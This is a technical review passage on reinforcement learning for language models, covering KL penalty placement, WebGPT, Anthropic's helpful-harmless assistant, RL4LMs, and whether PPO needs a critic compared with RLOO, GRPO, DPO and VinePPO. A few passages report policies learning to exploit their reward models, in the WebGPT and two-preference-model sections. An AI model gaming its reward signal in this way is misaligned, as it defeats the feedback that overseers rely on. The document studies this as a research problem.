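$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[k]=\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[k\,\nabla\log\pi\big]+\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\nabla k\big].$$

The gradient of the expected KL estimate has two parts, one from the change in which samples the policy draws and one from the change in the estimate on fixed samples. A penalty in the reward supplies the first part, and a term in the loss supplies the second. For the plain log ratio $k_1=\log\pi-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the second part is the average of $\nabla k_1=\nabla\log\pi$ over samples from the policy. This average is zero, which is also why subtracting a baseline doesn't bias the policy gradient. Putting the penalty in the reward therefore gives the whole gradient, while putting the same estimate in the loss adds noise but on average doesn't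 pull the policy towards the reference model.

With $k_3$ in the loss, the second part works out as

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\nabla k_3]=-\sum_a\rho(a)\,\nabla\log\pi(a)=\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\rho,\pi).$$

This pulls the policy back, but it reduces the divergence in the opposite direction, from the reference model to the policy. The two divergences are nearly equal when the models are close but can differ greatly when they are far apart.

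*A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) compared placing the KL estimate in the reward and in the loss, and reached matching conclusions for training on fresh samples. The plain log ratio gave an unbiased gradient and stable training when used in the reward, but a biased gradient and unstable training when used in the loss. GRPO's usual choice, $k_3$ in the loss, gave a biased gradient but stable training. Putting an estimate in both places recovers the correct gradient up to a constant factor, as the two-part formula suggests.

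These results favour PPO's traditional placement of the KL penalty in the reward. However, the formula assumes exact returns, and PPO with $\lambda$ below 1 gets part of the future penalty from the critic. If the critic predicts future divergence badly, the penalty's gradient is biased even though the KL estimate in the reward is unbiased.

### Reasoning models and a coefficient of zero

Some reasoning training drops the penalty. Yuan and colleagues, for example, set $\beta$ to 0 in their mathematics experiments, both with the standard recipe and with their improved method. One of the original reasons for the penalty is weaker in such tasks, because a program that checks the final answer doesn't become unreliable when the reasoning looks unusual, as a reward model may. Without the penalty, the critic's task is also simpler, since the value depends only on the chance that the policy will answer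 correctly.

Use of the KL penalty still varies. Lambert notes that developers also use it when they train reasoning models with automatically checked answers. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) used a small penalty coefficient of 0.001 to train language models on school mathematics problems.

The same paper reports that GRPO without a KL term collapsed when the reward came only at the end, with errors increasing during training. Those models started from scratch, with no pretrained reference model, and the KL term measured divergence from the recent policy snapshot that had generated the current batch. The collapse therefore supports limiting how far the policy moves while it reuses a batch, as PPO's clip is meant to do, but not keeping a reasoning model close to its starting point.

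## Longer episodes: web browsing and dialogue, 2021 and 2022

In OpenAI's papers on style, summaries and instructions, each episode was one prompt and one response. The value function predicted the final score from a partly written response, and the policy chose all the remaining tokens. In web browsing, by contrast, a model takes dozens of actions before it writes an answer, and in conversation an assistant has to respond to whatever the person says next.

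Chance then enters from outside the policy. Adding a token to a text always has the same result, so the value of an action was simply $r_t+V(s_{t+1})$. A search query may return useful pages or useless ones, and the value function has to average over both:

$$Q(s_t,a_t)=r_t+\mathbb{E}\big[V(s_{t+1})\mid s_t,a_t\big].$$

Suppose the value before a search is 0.5. Half the time the search finds a good source, which raises the value to 0.8, and otherwise the value falls to 0.4. The average value after a search is 0.6, so searching has an advantage of 0.1. But even with an exact value function, the residual in any one episode is either 0.3 or −0.1. PPO has to average out this noise over many episodes, each of which now takes longer.

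### WebGPT: commands as actions

In *WebGPT* (2021), Nakano, Hilton and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 models with 760 million, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters to answer questions using a text-based browser. Most of the questions came from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". The model reads a written summary of the browser's state, which includes the question and part of the current page, and issues a command, such as searching, following a link, scrolling or quoting a passage. Each command starts with a fresh context, so the model has no information about earlier steps beyond what is in the summary. When it stops browsing or reaches a limit, it writes an answer from the question and the passages it has quoted. During training, the limit on browsing actions varied at random between 20 and 100.

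The models were first trained on about 6,000 human demonstrations. Reward models were then trained on about 16,000 comparisons between finished answers, each accompanied by its references. In the PPO stage, the reward model's score was given only after the final answer, while the usual KL penalty applied at every token.

Nakano and colleagues treated each command as one timestep, and split longer completions, such as answers, into steps of up to 64 tokens. They set $\gamma=1$ and $\lambda=0.95$, and GAE counted these steps instead of tokens. In an episode with 50 commands and a four-step answer, the real score has a weight of $0.95^{53}$, or about 7%, in the advantage of the first command. With 20 commands the weight would be 31%, and with 100 it would be 0.5%. If GAE had counted tokens, and each command had ten, the weight would have been practically zero in all three cases. The larger steps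 therefore let the real score contribute directly to the first command's advantage, but in a long episode most of the information still had to come through the critic.

The value network estimated a value at every token of a command, but within the command PPO used these estimates only as a baseline, not in place of the real outcome. Nakano and colleagues describe this as avoiding "token-level bootstrapping". An error in the middle of a command could therefore add noise to the gradient, but only an error at a boundary between steps could bias it.

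WebGPT's policy and value function were separate networks. Nakano and colleagues say they chose this "for simplicity" and call sharing a network a promising direction for future research. Stiennon and colleagues had given a stronger reason a year earlier, that value updates could damage the policy. The difference may reflect the work on phasic policy gradient, in which a shared network did almost as well as separate ones. Two of the researchers on that work, Karl Cobbe and Jacob Hilton, also worked on WebGPT. The WebGPT paper doesn't give the value network's size or its starting weights.

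### Sixteen answers for each browsing run

After every complete episode, Nakano and colleagues inserted 15 more in which the model only wrote a new answer from the same references. They had found that answering accounted for slightly more of the variation in scores than browsing did, although it took far fewer steps. The extra answers made training about twice as sample-efficient.

If browsing takes 50 steps and answering takes four, an ordinary episode takes 54 steps to produce one score. Sixteen answers from one browsing run take $50+16\times4=114$ steps, or about seven per score. With a fixed number of steps, PPO therefore gets more than seven times as many scored answers but about half as many browsing runs, which is worthwhile when the answer matters as much as the search.

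The extra answers could also help the critic. It trains on the scores of 16 answers that all start from the same question and references, rather than the usual single outcome from each long text. If the scores have a standard deviation of 1, the average of 16 typically misses the true value by 0.25. The critic can then learn more reliably how good a set of references is, and these estimates feed into the advantages of the browsing commands because $\lambda$ is below 1. The paper doesn't measure how much of the improvement came from better value estimates.

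Browsing made each round of PPO take several hours. A round collected 256 steps from each of 256 parallel browsers, or 65,536 steps in all. PPO made a single pass over this data because computing time was scarcer than samples. With such large rounds, the policy drifted more slowly at first and the result depended less on the KL coefficient, so Nakano and colleagues could partly replace tuning the coefficient with early stopping.

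| Policy size | PPO rounds before stopping | KL divergence per episode |
|---|---|---|
| 760 million | 19 | 10.5 nats |
| 13 billion | 30 | 6.8 nats |
| 175 billion | 18 | About 12 nats |

The limits for the smaller models were chosen using human comparisons of a couple of stopping points for the largest model. A divergence of 12 nats is modest for a whole browsing episode, at about 0.2 nats per step over 54 steps.

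### PPO against best-of-n

OpenAI also tested a way to use WebGPT's reward model without reinforcement learning. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the model produces $n$ answers to a question, the reward model scores them, and the program returns the one with the highest score. With the 175-billion-parameter supervised model, human judges preferred the best of 64 answers to a single answer 68% of the time. They preferred a single answer from the PPO-trained model to one from the supervised model 58% of the time. Combining the two methods gave little benefit over best-of-$n$ alone, and OpenAI left reinforcement learning out of its main evaluation. Judges preferred the best-of-64 model's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time and to Reddit's top-voted answers 69% of the time.

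On the reward model's scale, a difference of one point corresponds to a preference rate of 73%, so PPO's rate of 58% corresponds to 0.32 points and best-of-64's rate of 68% to 0.75. PPO therefore achieved a bit less than half the gain of best-of-64. PPO's extra computation happens once, in training, whereas best-of-64 needs 64 attempts for every question, so PPO remains useful when the compute available per answer is limited.

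Nakano and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference. With 64 attempts, the model can visit many more websites, and the reward model can score the results afterwards. The reward model had learned mainly from answers by supervised and best-of-$n$ models, so PPO may have exploited its errors more than best-of-$n$ did. PPO also needs tuning. It makes the policy's output less varied, which could explain why applying best-of-$n$ after PPO added so little.

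Another possible reason is credit assignment. Best-of-$n$ only has to rank finished answers, while PPO has to determine which of dozens of commands contributed to a score. A better critic might have narrowed the gap, but the paper doesn't report the critic's accuracy or compare critic designs. A similar gap also appeared outside browsing. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, which used ordinary single responses, reinforcement learning tended to improve more slowly than best-of-$n$ as KL divergence increased.

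The measured gain from PPO also depends on how well the supervised baseline is tuned. PPO seemed to help much more at first, but tuning the supervised model's number of training passes and sampling temperature closed much of the gap. Other reported gains from PPO could be inflated for the same reason.

### Anthropic's assistant: one reply per episode

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes dialogue assistants with 13 million to 52 billion parameters that Anthropic trained with PPO. Crowdworkers chatted with a model that offered two replies at each turn. Some asked for help and picked the more helpful reply, while others tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the more harmful one. Anthropic trained reward models, which it calls preference models, on these choices.

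According to the appendix, each training episode was a single reply. The prompt was a conversation that ended with a human message, and the policy wrote the next reply, of at most 128 tokens, which the preference model scored. Anthropic took 137,000 prompts from its crowdworkers' conversations and had a language model write another 369,000. The main text instead describes a full conversation as one trajectory, with each reply as a timestep and a single reward at the end.

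Treating each reply as a separate episode makes the value function's task much simpler, because it doesn't have to predict the person's next message or the quality of later replies. But the return also leaves out a reply's effect on the rest of the conversation. If a user asks an ambiguous question, a clarifying question might lead to a much better answer two turns later. The policy gets credit for that only if crowdworkers already valued the clarifying question when they saw it, so that the preference model scores it highly.

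Wu and colleagues had met a similar choice in their work on books, where one episode could cover more or less of the tree of summaries. They pointed out that longer episodes train the policy on inputs more like those it will meet in use, but the same computation then covers fewer trees, and the reward model has to judge less familiar text. Anthropic chose short episodes and found evidence of a drawback. Other models had written the earlier turns of each conversation in training, but the trained model wrote them itself in tests with crowdworkers. The preference model's scores on held-out training prompts predicted much better results than crowdworkers' choices showed, and this difference in who wrote the earlier turns explained a significant part of the error. Training on several turns would have required a second model to play the human, which Anthropic left for later.

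For PPO, Anthropic used a clipping range of 0.2, $\gamma=1$, no entropy bonus and a learning rate 1% of that used in pretraining. It made one pass over each batch when comparing model sizes, two in the robustness tests and four for the final models. More passes usually made training more stable. The paper's account of its reinforcement learning doesn't specify whether the value function was a separate network, how large it was, how it was initialized or what value of $\lambda$ was used. It says the general approach followed Stiennon and colleagues, but the steps it lists don't mention a critic.

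Crowdworkers preferred the best trained model's replies to those of hired professional writers about 57% of the time, although Anthropic considered the writers' questions rather easy. Reinforcement learning lowered the small models' scores on standard benchmarks but raised those of the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models on most tasks. The larger models improved without the pretraining data that InstructGPT mixed into its reinforcement learning.

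### Reward and the square root of KL

For much of training, the relation between the score and the square root of the KL divergence was nearly linear. Anthropic's explanation is that a small change to the policy changes the average reward in proportion to the size of the change, but changes the divergence in proportion to the square of that size.

To see this, write the new policy as

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\big(1+\varepsilon h(y)\big),$$

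where $h$ describes which responses become more likely and averages zero under the starting policy. For small $\varepsilon$,

$$\mathrm{KL}\approx\tfrac12\varepsilon^2\operatorname{Var}(h),\qquad \text{gain in score}=\varepsilon\operatorname{Cov}(h,r).$$

Eliminating $\varepsilon$ gives

$$\text{gain}\approx c\,\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores and $c$ is the correlation between $h$ and the score. If training raises the probability of each response in proportion to how far its score exceeds the average, $c$ is 1 and the formula matches the one for the best policy under a KL penalty with normally distributed scores. Noisy or biased advantages would push the policy in directions unrelated to the score and lower $c$. A poor critic should therefore make the line less steep, though Anthropic didn't use the slope to test one.

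The derivation assumes a small change, but a divergence of a few nats is already a large change for a whole response. The argument can still hold if the change at each token is small and the score is roughly a sum over tokens. Anthropic also noticed a similar pattern in the best-of-$n$ results of Stiennon and colleagues, which suggests that PPO was mostly selecting among responses the model could already give.

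Anthropic speculated that the line might be an upper limit on the reward available at a given divergence. Later work, which measured quality with a more reliable judge, replaced the line with a curve that bends downwards. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (September 2026), Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias derived an upper limit that also depends on how much preference data the reward model learned from, and proved that a suitable procedure can reach it. They tested their formula on best-of-$n$ and on reweighting responses by score, using a 70-billion-parameter model as the true judge and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. It explained 97% to 99% of the variation. Neither procedure needs a critic, so the results don't show how close PPO comes to the limit.

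### Two preference models and weekly updates

To find out when the policy began to exploit its reward model, Anthropic split the comparisons in half and trained a preference model on each half. PPO maximised the score from one model, and the other was an independent check. The two models' scores agreed closely for about 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used for training gave higher scores than the other, a sign that the policy had learned to exploit it. Larger preference models were harder to exploit. Anthropic notes that the test can miss mistakes that both models share, which is a real limitation because the same crowdworkers supplied both halves.

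Preference models were least reliable at high scores, where they had little data. So for about five weeks, Anthropic had crowdworkers talk to its latest policies. Roughly once a week, it added the new comparisons to the old ones and trained new preference models and policies. To separate the effect of fresh data from the effect of more data, it compared two runs with equally large datasets. One used 44,000 comparisons from the initial models, and the other used an even mixture from the initial models, best-of-$n$ sampling and the weekly policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

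Anthropic trained a new policy in each round, so the reward model stayed fixed during each run, unlike in Ziegler and colleagues' online training.

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, December 2022) kept PPO and the earlier hyperparameters but replaced the human labels for harmlessness with those of a language model, which compared pairs of replies according to written principles. A preference model learned from 182,831 of these comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. When the labelling model reasoned before choosing, the probabilities it gave were nearly always close to 0% or 100%, and the trained policy gave extreme responses. Limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60% made the responses less extreme. The resulting assistants were less harmful at a given level of helpfulness than those trained on human labels. The paper's description of its reinforcement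 learning doesn't mention the value function.

### RL4LMs

*Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (Ramamurthy et al., October 2022) introduced RL4LMs, an open library for training language models with PPO and related algorithms. The library worked with Hugging Face's models and accepted almost any reward, from a sentiment classifier to a measure of word overlap. Researchers outside the large companies could use it with small models such as GPT-2 and T5. It came with a benchmark of seven tasks, including summarisation, translation and dialogue, and each episode was a single output, even in the dialogue task.

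The paper describes its critic clearly. The policy and value function are separate networks with no shared layers. Both start from the same pretrained language model, and the value network has a new output layer with random weights. Copying a reward model, as OpenAI did, would often have been impossible because many of the rewards were formulas and not neural networks. (The printed pseudocode trains the value function to predict the reward at each step instead of the return. This is presumably a slip, since such a critic would ignore the final score until the last token.)

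Natural language policy optimisation (NLPO), introduced with the same library, is a version of PPO that restricts the choice of tokens. It keeps a periodically refreshed copy of the policy and allows only the most likely tokens that together make up 90% of the copy's probability. The task in the table is to continue film reviews with 48 tokens of positive text. Lower perplexity means that GPT-2 assigns the text's tokens higher probability, a sign that the text is more natural.

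| | Sentiment | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.489 | 32.2 |
| PPO | 0.602 | 33.8 |
| NLPO | 0.611 | 33.8 |
| PPO, no discounting (γ = 1) | 0.651 | 41.0 |
| NLPO, no discounting (γ = 1) | 0.624 | 43.7 |
| PPO, no KL penalty | 0.838 | 41.9 |
| NLPO, no KL penalty | 0.858 | 41.4 |

NLPO's advantage over PPO on this task is tiny, and when both started from a supervised model, PPO had the higher sentiment score, 0.626 against 0.620. Across the benchmark, Ramamurthy and colleagues found that NLPO generally did better than PPO in both automatic and human evaluations, and that each method usually worked best after supervised training. Both methods used the same type of critic, so the comparison provides no evidence about how to build one.

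The result on discounting is more surprising, since OpenAI and Anthropic both used $\gamma=1$. PPO with a critic can still give different tokens different advantages at that setting, so Ramamurthy and colleagues aren't quite right to argue that it amounts to treating the whole response as a single action. Another possible explanation is that discounting strengthens the KL penalty relative to the final score, as a low $\lambda$ does when the critic is poor. At the first of 48 tokens, the score counts for 62% of its full value with $\gamma=0.99$, the figure in the paper's list of settings, or 9% with 0.95, the figure in its text. The undiscounted runs also reached higher sentiment scores, so part of their loss in naturalness may result from the higher reward.

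These runs were also very short, at 64,000 steps. If a step is one token, as the paper defines it, that is about 1,300 continuations, compared with 2 million in the 2019 style tasks. A value network with a randomly initialized output layer had little time to learn, so a discount that limits how far ahead it must predict may have helped more than it would in a longer run.

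## Whether a critic is needed: methods that dropped it and methods that rebuilt it

Every language-model system described so far that used PPO or A2C trained some kind of critic. From 2023, researchers published methods that work without one, and others responded by building better critics.

Without a critic, the policy gradient can still be correct on average, because subtracting a baseline doesn't bias it, but it is noisier. Every token of a response gets the same multiplier, the score minus a baseline that depends only on the prompt. If a response scores above the baseline because of one useful step out of ten, the update makes all ten steps more likely, and the effects on the other nine cancel out only over many samples. Researchers disagree about whether a trained network removes this noise with less compute than extra samples would, and whether the network's own errors do more harm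 than the noise.

### The case against the critic

PPO holds up to four models in memory and trains two of them, which *Back to Basics* lists among the method's main drawbacks. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025) puts the memory for the value network and its optimiser at 112 gigabytes when the policy has 7 billion parameters. A smaller critic reduces this memory use, but removing the critic eliminates it, along with the work of tuning a second network.

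*DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, gives the same reason and adds that the critic is hard to train. A reward model usually scores only the end of a response, so the critic gets no direct signal about the value at earlier tokens. *Back to Basics* concludes that, because the reward comes at the end, there is no need to model partial responses at all.

A reward that arrives only at the end makes a critic harder to train, but it also makes a good critic more useful. In chess, for example, the result comes only at the end of the game, yet some positions are clearly better than others, and programs such as AlphaZero train a network to recognise them.

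The remaining argument is that gradients are much less noisy for a pretrained policy than for the randomly initialised policies used in robotics and video games. *Back to Basics* measured how a 7-billion-parameter Llama model spreads probability over its vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. After the first token of a response, the model put on average about 60% of the probability on its top choice and more than 90% on its top 16.

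This concentration helps less than it may seem to. If token $j$ has probability $p_j$, the gradient of the chosen token's log-probability with respect to the logits has an average squared length of

$$1-\sum_j p_j^2 .$$

This quantity is almost 1 when the policy chooses evenly among thousands of tokens and almost 0 when the policy is nearly certain. If the top token has an average probability of 60%, the quantity is between 0.4 and 0.64. Concentrating probability on the top token therefore removes roughly half of this source of noise, and the rest adds up over the length of the response.

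An experiment in the same paper is more persuasive. The team ran PPO on Anthropic's dialogue data with $\lambda$ set to 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1. The reward rose with each increase, so the policy did best at $\lambda=1$, where PPO uses the critic only as a baseline. Removing PPO's clip did no harm, because the clip took effect less than 5% of the time. The dialogue responses were short, however, and Yuan and colleagues later found that on long mathematical reasoning, a policy trained with $\lambda=1$ did much worse than one trained with $\lambda=0.95$.

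### Averages in place of a critic

All of those runs still trained a critic. To remove it, *Back to Basics* turned to REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method from 1992, and treated the whole response as one action. In the simplest version, the baseline is the running average of all scores so far. A better version, REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), samples $k$ responses to each prompt and compares each response with the others:

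$$\hat g=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big(R_i-\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R_j\Big)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x).$$

Here $R_i$ is the score of response $y_i$ minus its KL penalty. No response affects its own baseline, so the gradient estimate is unbiased. The average $R$ of the other responses estimates the value of the prompt, which is what a critic would predict before the first token. It does not measure how the expected reward changes as the response is generated.

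GRPO also samples a group of responses, but it subtracts the average of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

Every token of response $i$ receives this advantage, which goes into PPO's clipped objective. GRPO puts the KL penalty in the loss, so $R_i$ is the plain score. The original GRPO objective also averages over the tokens of each response, so a token in a 1,000-token response counts a tenth as much as one in a 100-token response.

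Suppose four responses to one prompt score 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, and ignore the KL penalty.

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average of the other three | 0.67 | 1 | 1.17 | 1.17 |
| RLOO advantage | 1.33 | 0 | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| Score minus group average | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| GRPO advantage | 1.63 | 0 | −0.82 | −0.82 |

Each RLOO advantage is exactly 4/3 of the difference between the response's score and the group average. Kazemnejad and colleagues object that GRPO biases the gradient by including each response in its own baseline. But Wei and colleagues show in an appendix that, without the division by the standard deviation, including the response only multiplies the expected gradient by a constant and leaves its direction unchanged.

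Dividing by the standard deviation has a larger effect. If the four scores were 1.02, 1, 0.99 and 0.99, the GRPO advantages would be the same as in the table, although the responses would be almost equally good. The distortion is limited with right-or-wrong rewards because, according to Wei and colleagues, a group of up to 16 responses that includes both successes and failures has a standard deviation of at least 0.24. Continuous scores have no such minimum, and in one of Wei and colleagues' simulated control tasks the division hurt GRPO's performance.

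A group in which every response gets the same score has advantages of 0, so it contributes nothing to the policy gradient. If the policy solves a problem 5% of the time, all the responses fail in 81% of groups of four but only 4% of groups of 64. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 responses per question. Larger groups also make the baseline more accurate. RLOO's baseline is the average of the other $k-1$ scores, which makes the variance higher than a perfect prompt-level baseline would by a fraction $1/(k-1)$, or 100% for pairs, 33% for groups of four and under 2% for groups of 64.

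*Back to Basics* compared these methods on Reddit summaries and on Anthropic's dialogue data. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred a model's response to a reference response.

| | Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Llama 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| Critic as a baseline only, no clip | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| Running average as the baseline | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
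| RLOO, 2 responses per prompt | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% |
| RLOO, 4 responses per prompt | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |

In the most relevant comparison, a trained critic with billions of parameters did no better as a baseline than a running average, a single number that did not vary with the prompt. This weakens the case for a critic, at least on short responses.

The gap between RLOO and PPO is less reliable. On the Llama dialogue task, PPO's responses averaged only 16.5 tokens, compared with about 60 for RLOO, so something went wrong in that run. Yuan and colleagues traced a similar shortening to errors in the critic, but poor tuning is an equally plausible cause here. PPO worked well in Hugging Face's summarization runs with the same Pythia models.

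When GRPO appeared, there was even less evidence to support it as a replacement for PPO. It raised DeepSeekMath's 7-billion-parameter model from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems. Because those gains are measured against the supervised model that GRPO started from, they show that training without a critic works but don't establish that it works better than training with one.

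### Removing the reward model as well

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, removed the critic, the reward model and the sampling of new responses. Their method, DPO, rearranges the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty to give the score of a response $y$ as $m(y)$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Here $m(y)$ is $\beta$ times the log ratio of the response's probabilities under the policy and the reference model. The Bradley–Terry loss uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so the extra term cancels, leaving a loss on the policy itself, $-\log\sigma\big(m(y_w)-m(y_l)\big)$, where labellers preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$. Training becomes classification of existing comparisons, with no future reward for a critic to predict. Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as good as PPO with models of up to 6 billion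 parameters. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, trained 13-billion-parameter models with both methods on the same five preference datasets. PPO scored 0.7 points higher on average, with its largest lead in coding (2.9 points), while DPO was 2.5 points ahead on truthfulness. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the critic, because PPO also trained on fresh responses scored by a reward model, which RLOO and GRPO do without a critic.

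### How well value networks estimate value

Kazemnejad and colleagues tested whether PPO's critic identifies which tokens matter, since the success of methods without a critic would be surprising if it did. They trained models with 1.1 and 7 billion parameters on GSM8K and MATH, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. They divided solutions into steps, had the policy continue from each step 256 times, and used the success rate as the true value.

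For the 7-billion-parameter model on MATH, the critic's estimates were rarely within 0.05 of the true value at first, but about 65% were by the end of training. The critic often gave high values to hopeless solutions and low values to promising ones. Its errors grew towards the end of a solution, perhaps because the opening steps resembled ones it had been trained on. For most of training, it picked the best of five next steps sampled from the same point little more often than chance.

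Yet the same critics looked well trained by the usual measure, with an explained variance of 0.7 to 0.9. This is possible because a critic can explain most of the variation in results by distinguishing easy problems from hard ones, while the differences between five possible next steps are usually small. Most steps in the solutions hardly changed the chance of success. So explained variance, which researchers often monitor during training, is a poor guide to whether a critic can assign credit within a response.

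Kazemnejad and colleagues replaced the critic with more sampling. A program can return a language model to any point in a response simply by giving it the text so far, whereas typical reinforcement learning environments rarely allow a restart from the middle. VinePPO has the policy continue from the start of each step $K$ times and averages the results:

$$\hat V(s_t)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}R(\eta_k),$$

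where $\eta_k$ is one of the sampled continuations. The advantage of a step is the change in this estimate from the start of the step to its end, and every token in the step receives it. The continuations serve only to estimate values, and the policy does not train on them.

With nine continuations per step, VinePPO generates about 50 full solutions' worth of extra text for each solution of ten equal steps. Each training iteration took up to twice as long as PPO's for the 7-billion-parameter model and up to five times as long for the smaller one. But VinePPO needed far fewer iterations, so it matched PPO's best accuracy in about two thirds of the time with the larger model and a third of the time with the smaller one. Using nine continuations instead of one or three improved accuracy.

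Some of this improvement comes from removing noise that even a perfect critic would leave when $\lambda=1$. Kazemnejad and colleagues attribute the improvement to better value estimates, on the grounds that the two methods are otherwise the same. But their PPO runs used $\lambda=1$, so each advantage was the actual result minus the critic's estimate. If the policy has a 50% chance of success, the result alone has a standard deviation of 0.5, however good the critic is. VinePPO replaces the result with another average of nine continuations, so the advantage has a standard deviation of 0.24 for a step that doesn't change the chance of success.

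The PPO critic in these tests was a separate network of the same size as the policy, as in Stiennon and colleagues' 2020 design. Separate parameters are evidently not enough to make a critic's estimates accurate within a response. But OpenAI's critic for summaries may have been better, because it started from the reward model whose scores it had to predict, whereas Kazemnejad and colleagues had no reward model to start from. A 48-token summary is also probably easier to judge than an unfinished proof, in which one mistake can change the result from 1 to 0. If OpenAI's critic made similar errors, they would have done more harm, because OpenAI used $\lambda=0.95$, at which errors bias the policy gradient as well as adding noise. The experiments did not include a value head on the policy, so they do not bear on the 2020 comparison between separate and shared networks.

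In *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs*, Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues (2026) argue on theoretical grounds that training without a critic may still assign credit because backpropagation through the attention layers carries information from later tokens back to earlier ones.

### Better critics

Some researchers kept the trained critic and changed how much PPO relies on it. VAPO, which ByteDance researchers published in 2025 after their work on PPO's collapse, adjusts $\lambda$ to the length of the response. Wei and colleagues give the rule as

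$$\lambda(H)=1-\frac{1}{\alpha H},$$

where $H$ is the number of tokens and $\alpha$ is a constant. However long a response grows, the real score keeps a weight near $e^{-1/\alpha}$ in the first token's advantage, which is about 14% for $\alpha=0.5$ and 51% for $\alpha=1.5$.

Under this rule, OpenAI's $\lambda$ of 0.95 corresponds to an $\alpha$ of about 0.42 for a 48-token summary, a moderate reliance on the critic, but only 0.02 for a 1,000-token response. A setting that was reasonable in 2020 therefore became extreme as responses grew longer.

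Experiments by Shan and colleagues suggested that ordinary critics don't improve with size because they have to produce a value in a single pass. Their generative critic is a language model that writes out an assessment of the unfinished solution before giving a whole number from 0 to 10, which the program divides by 10. Its prompt also includes the policy's size and recent average reward, because the value depends on the policy.

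They first trained the critic to imitate assessments written by GPT-5, then used reinforcement learning to make its estimates accurate. For an estimate $v$ and an actual result $R$ of 0 or 1, the critic's reward was $1-(R-v)^2$. If the true chance of success is $p$, the average reward is

$$1-p(1-p)-(p-v)^2,$$

which is highest when $v=p$. They used REINFORCE for this, so the critic's own training needed no critic.

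GPT-5 was not a good critic without this training. Its mean squared error was 0.129, compared with 0.051 for the trained critic, which had only 8 billion parameters. A strong model can judge whether a solution is sound, but that doesn't make it accurate at predicting how often a particular weaker model will finish the solution correctly. The generative critic picked the best of eight possible continuations 33% of the time and an ordinary critic 20%, so both were far from reliable, though better than the 12.5% expected by chance.

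Shan and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter policy with each method. VC-PPO, Yuan and colleagues' version of PPO, trains an ordinary critic before it trains the policy. The last column averages six mathematics benchmarks, including the three shown.

| | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | MATH-500 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 26.5% | 69.7% | 87.2% | 50.2% |
| RLOO | 24.8% | 68.8% | 87.6% | 49.9% |
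| VC-PPO | 25.8% | 70.8% | 87.5% | 50.4% |
| PPO with a generative critic | 30.0% | 74.5% | 87.5% | 51.9% |

The generative critic leads VC-PPO by a modest 1.5 points, mostly because of AIME and AMC, which have only 30 and 40 problems. But runs with different random seeds gave the same ranking, and the lead was still growing late in training. The method needs about 2.1 times as much computation per iteration as standard PPO. Shan and colleagues compare the methods at the same number of training steps, so a GRPO run with the same total computation might have narrowed the gap.

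VC-PPO finished only 0.2 points above GRPO in this study, although the original VC-PPO paper reported a 6-point lead on AIME. Both critic-based methods learned faster than GRPO and RLOO early on, but VC-PPO then lost its advantage. An ordinary critic may therefore help early in a run but contribute little by the end.

Other methods from 2026 fall between dropping the critic and rebuilding it. Wei and colleagues mention EVPO, which switches between a critic and a sampled average according to the critic's explained variance, and Tether, which mixes the two. They also cite SAPO, in which the critic shares the policy's main layers, as it did in 2019.

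### When a critic is worth having

Most of these comparisons used a single batch size. VAPO, for example, trained on batches of 512 responses. In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, published in November 2026, Wei and colleagues argue that batch size largely determines which method performs better. Larger batches average out noise, GRPO's main weakness, but they can't remove the bias from an inaccurate critic.

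They express this in terms of the direction of the policy gradient. Let $c$ be the cosine of the angle between a method's average gradient and the true one, and let $\nu$ be the method's noise relative to the size of its average gradient. For a batch of $B$ responses, the expected cosine between the estimated and true gradients is approximately

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}.$$

The expected cosine rises with the batch size but never exceeds $c$. Suppose PPO has $c=0.8$ and $\nu=100$, while GRPO has $c=1$ and $\nu=400$.

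| Batch size | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 433 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 10,000 | 0.80 | 0.98 |

With these figures, PPO gives the better gradient direction in batches of up to 433 responses, and GRPO does in larger ones. Longer tasks can raise this threshold. Each action adds its own random contribution to the gradient while the total reward stays between 0 and 1, so GRPO's noise can grow in proportion to the number of actions.

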